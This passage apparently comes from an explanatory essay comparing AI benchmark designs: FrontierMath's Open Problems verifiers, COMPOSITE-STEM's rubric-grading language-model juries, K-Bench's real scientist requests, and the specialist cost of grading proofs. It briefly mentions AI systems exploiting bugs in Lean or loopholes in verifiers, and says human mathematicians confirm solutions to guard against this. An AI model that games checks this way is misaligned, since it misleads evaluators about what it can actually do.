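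Epoch AI chose another kind of program for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. Its *About FrontierMath* gives three reasons for not using Lean: some of the problems are hard to formalise, the benchmark would test skill at formalising as well as mathematical ability, and AI systems might exploit bugs in Lean.

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews them. A problem in the lowest of the four tiers, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution in the highest tier would interest mathematicians in every field.

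Each problem has a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. Verifiers are possible when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. One of Epoch's examples is factoring large integers. Multiplying 83 by 97 is easy, but finding those factors from their product, 8,051, usually takes some searching. A verifier could give an AI system's program a large integer that no known method can factor within a time limit, enforce that limit and multiply the factors the program returns. Success would be strong evidence of a new method, but it wouldn't prove that the method always works.

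A badly chosen number could make this test too easy. Since $8051 = 90^2 - 7^2$, a solver who knows how to factor a difference of squares gets $(90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97$ without a new method. If a verifier's large numbers had the same weakness, it would accept a solution that contained nothing new. Epoch tests its verifiers on related problems with known solutions, but it also has a mathematician confirm every accepted solution before adding it to the headline count. This confirmation takes expert time only when a system appears to have succeeded.

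Epoch runs each model four times on every problem. It retires a problem once somebody has solved it, so it reports results as a growing list of solved problems rather than as percentage scores. Mathematicians solved one accepted problem while Epoch was still preparing the set, so Epoch removed it before launch.

Failure is harder to interpret, because Epoch roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution. A verifier can check whether an object has the required properties, but it usually can't show that no such object exists.

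Only OpenAI had bought access to the verifiers at launch. This matters less than its access to the original FrontierMath did, because there are no answers to leak and a valid solution would be a real discovery however many attempts it took. But more attempts give a system more chances to find a loophole in a verifier, which is another reason to have a mathematician check the solution.

### Fields without verifiers

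The verifiers best suit combinatorics and number theory, which have many finite objects to look for. Other areas can contribute when they have similar problems, as knot theory does. General theories and statements about every possible case mostly don't fit.

Every system disproved the claim in First Proof's problem 7 with a specific counterexample, and a program could probably check such a counterexample. Problem 2 instead asks for a proof that the smallest possible proportions of a certain folded band approach $\sqrt{3}$. A program could check one band with proportions slightly above $\sqrt{3}$, but it could not confirm that every band below $\sqrt{3}$ is impossible.

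In biology and medicine, a program can check a calculation or a simulated result, but many questions, such as what adult snakeflies eat, need an experiment.

### COMPOSITE-STEM's rubrics and language-model juries

The company PortexAI released COMPOSITE-STEM in April 2026, with 70 tasks by 20 contributors: 23 in chemistry, 20 each in physics and biology, and 7 in mathematics. An AI agent works on each task in an isolated computing environment, where it can run code and install scientific software.

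*COMPOSITE-Stem* describes how contributors watched leading models attempt their draft tasks. Portex discussed the tasks with them in live calls and sent them reports on the runs, and the contributors revised the wording and grading rules. The reports exposed errors, but the contributors were also looking for tasks that distinguished between models, so they had some of the same incentives as the contributors to CMT-Benchmark.

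Half the tasks still have an exact stored answer. A jury of five language models grades another 34 with rubrics, and one task combines both methods. The rubrics have 2.6 criteria on average and at most 40. Each model votes pass or fail on each criterion, and the majority decides.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 21.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 18.6%, Grok 4.20 with 5.7% and GPT-5.4 with 4.3%. The top two are two tasks apart, and each model had one attempt per task. Agents were limited to ten turns, and Gemini reached that limit in 26 of its 70 runs. All 26 counted as failures, so the score partly measures whether an agent can finish within ten turns.

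The jury was most divided over the better models. It split three to two on 15 of 110 judgements for Claude, compared with 2 of 97 for Grok. The paper attributes this to stronger models giving more borderline answers, while weaker ones are plainly wrong. That is plausible, but the close votes mean that changing one judge could affect the leading scores most.

According to the paper, there has been no full external audit, and Portex points instead to its own review and the contributors' earlier vetting. But vetting people doesn't check their new tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam had many faults despite its reviews. An outside reader might also have noticed that the paper's text implies Claude failed to deliver a valid answer within the limit in 7 runs, while its table of failures lists 20.

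### K-Bench's real requests

*K-Bench* uses scientists' real requests as tasks, so it needs no specialists to invent them. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took the first messages from 200 randomly chosen sessions on K-Dense Web, their company's AI service for scientists, and kept the 178 that all nine models in the test completed. The requests are unedited, and 70% have files attached. A user might send gene-expression data and ask which genes differ between samples.

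This avoids a weakness of CritPt, whose topics depend on which physicists took part, but K-Bench's topics depend on who uses K-Dense and for what. K-Bench also drops requests that any model refused, which removes some sensitive subjects.

The requests have no reference answers. Three language models read each transcript, open any files the system produced and score the work on eight dimensions. They aren't told which system they are judging. A score of 8 out of 10 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges scored Claude Opus 5 higher. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two of the nine models reached 8.

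Brueckner and colleagues therefore trust the models' general ranking more than their scores. The judges gave lower marks for scientific accuracy (6.22) than for communication (7.33), and flagged overclaiming in 31% of assessments. These findings are useful to developers, but without a human baseline or a check by scientists, nobody knows whether scientists would accept work that scored 8.

### Comparing the designs

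| Test | Items | Specialists' work | Repeating the test | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June | 10 | Contributing problems, then about 12 hours of grading per AI proof | Problems are public, but new proofs need referees | Missed errors, differing standards |
| Open Problems | Changes as problems are solved | Writing verifiers and confirming solutions | A program can rerun it cheaply | Loopholes, problems with no solution |
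| COMPOSITE-STEM | 70 | Writing and revising tasks and rubrics (hours not reported) | Tasks and grading software are public | Faulty tasks or rubrics, jury errors |
| K-Bench | 178 | None | Only K-Dense has the tasks | Judges' errors, no human standard |

The First Proof problems become public after each round, so later models may have trained on them. Later graders may also use a different standard. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tested another system on the October problems, but had a language model grade that system's results against the published answers. The paper says these grades are not reviews of the proofs, so they can't be compared directly with the referees' scores.

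Stored answers still take the least specialist time when testing many models on many questions, although models had solved all but two of the Leipzig questions by the end of Stump and colleagues' first tests. The twenty specialists in the earlier example could produce 50 reviewed questions in their 800 hours and use them to test any number of models. At First Proof's rate, they could grade about 65 proofs in the same time, enough for six systems to attempt each of ten problems once.

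Automatic proof checkers could reduce that cost, and researchers can use referee reports to test them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs from First Proof's June round, in which referees had found 24 errors. Only three of the proofs are correct, so a checker that accepted all three could still reject more than half of all correct proofs (the 95% confidence interval for its false rejection rate is 0% to 56%).
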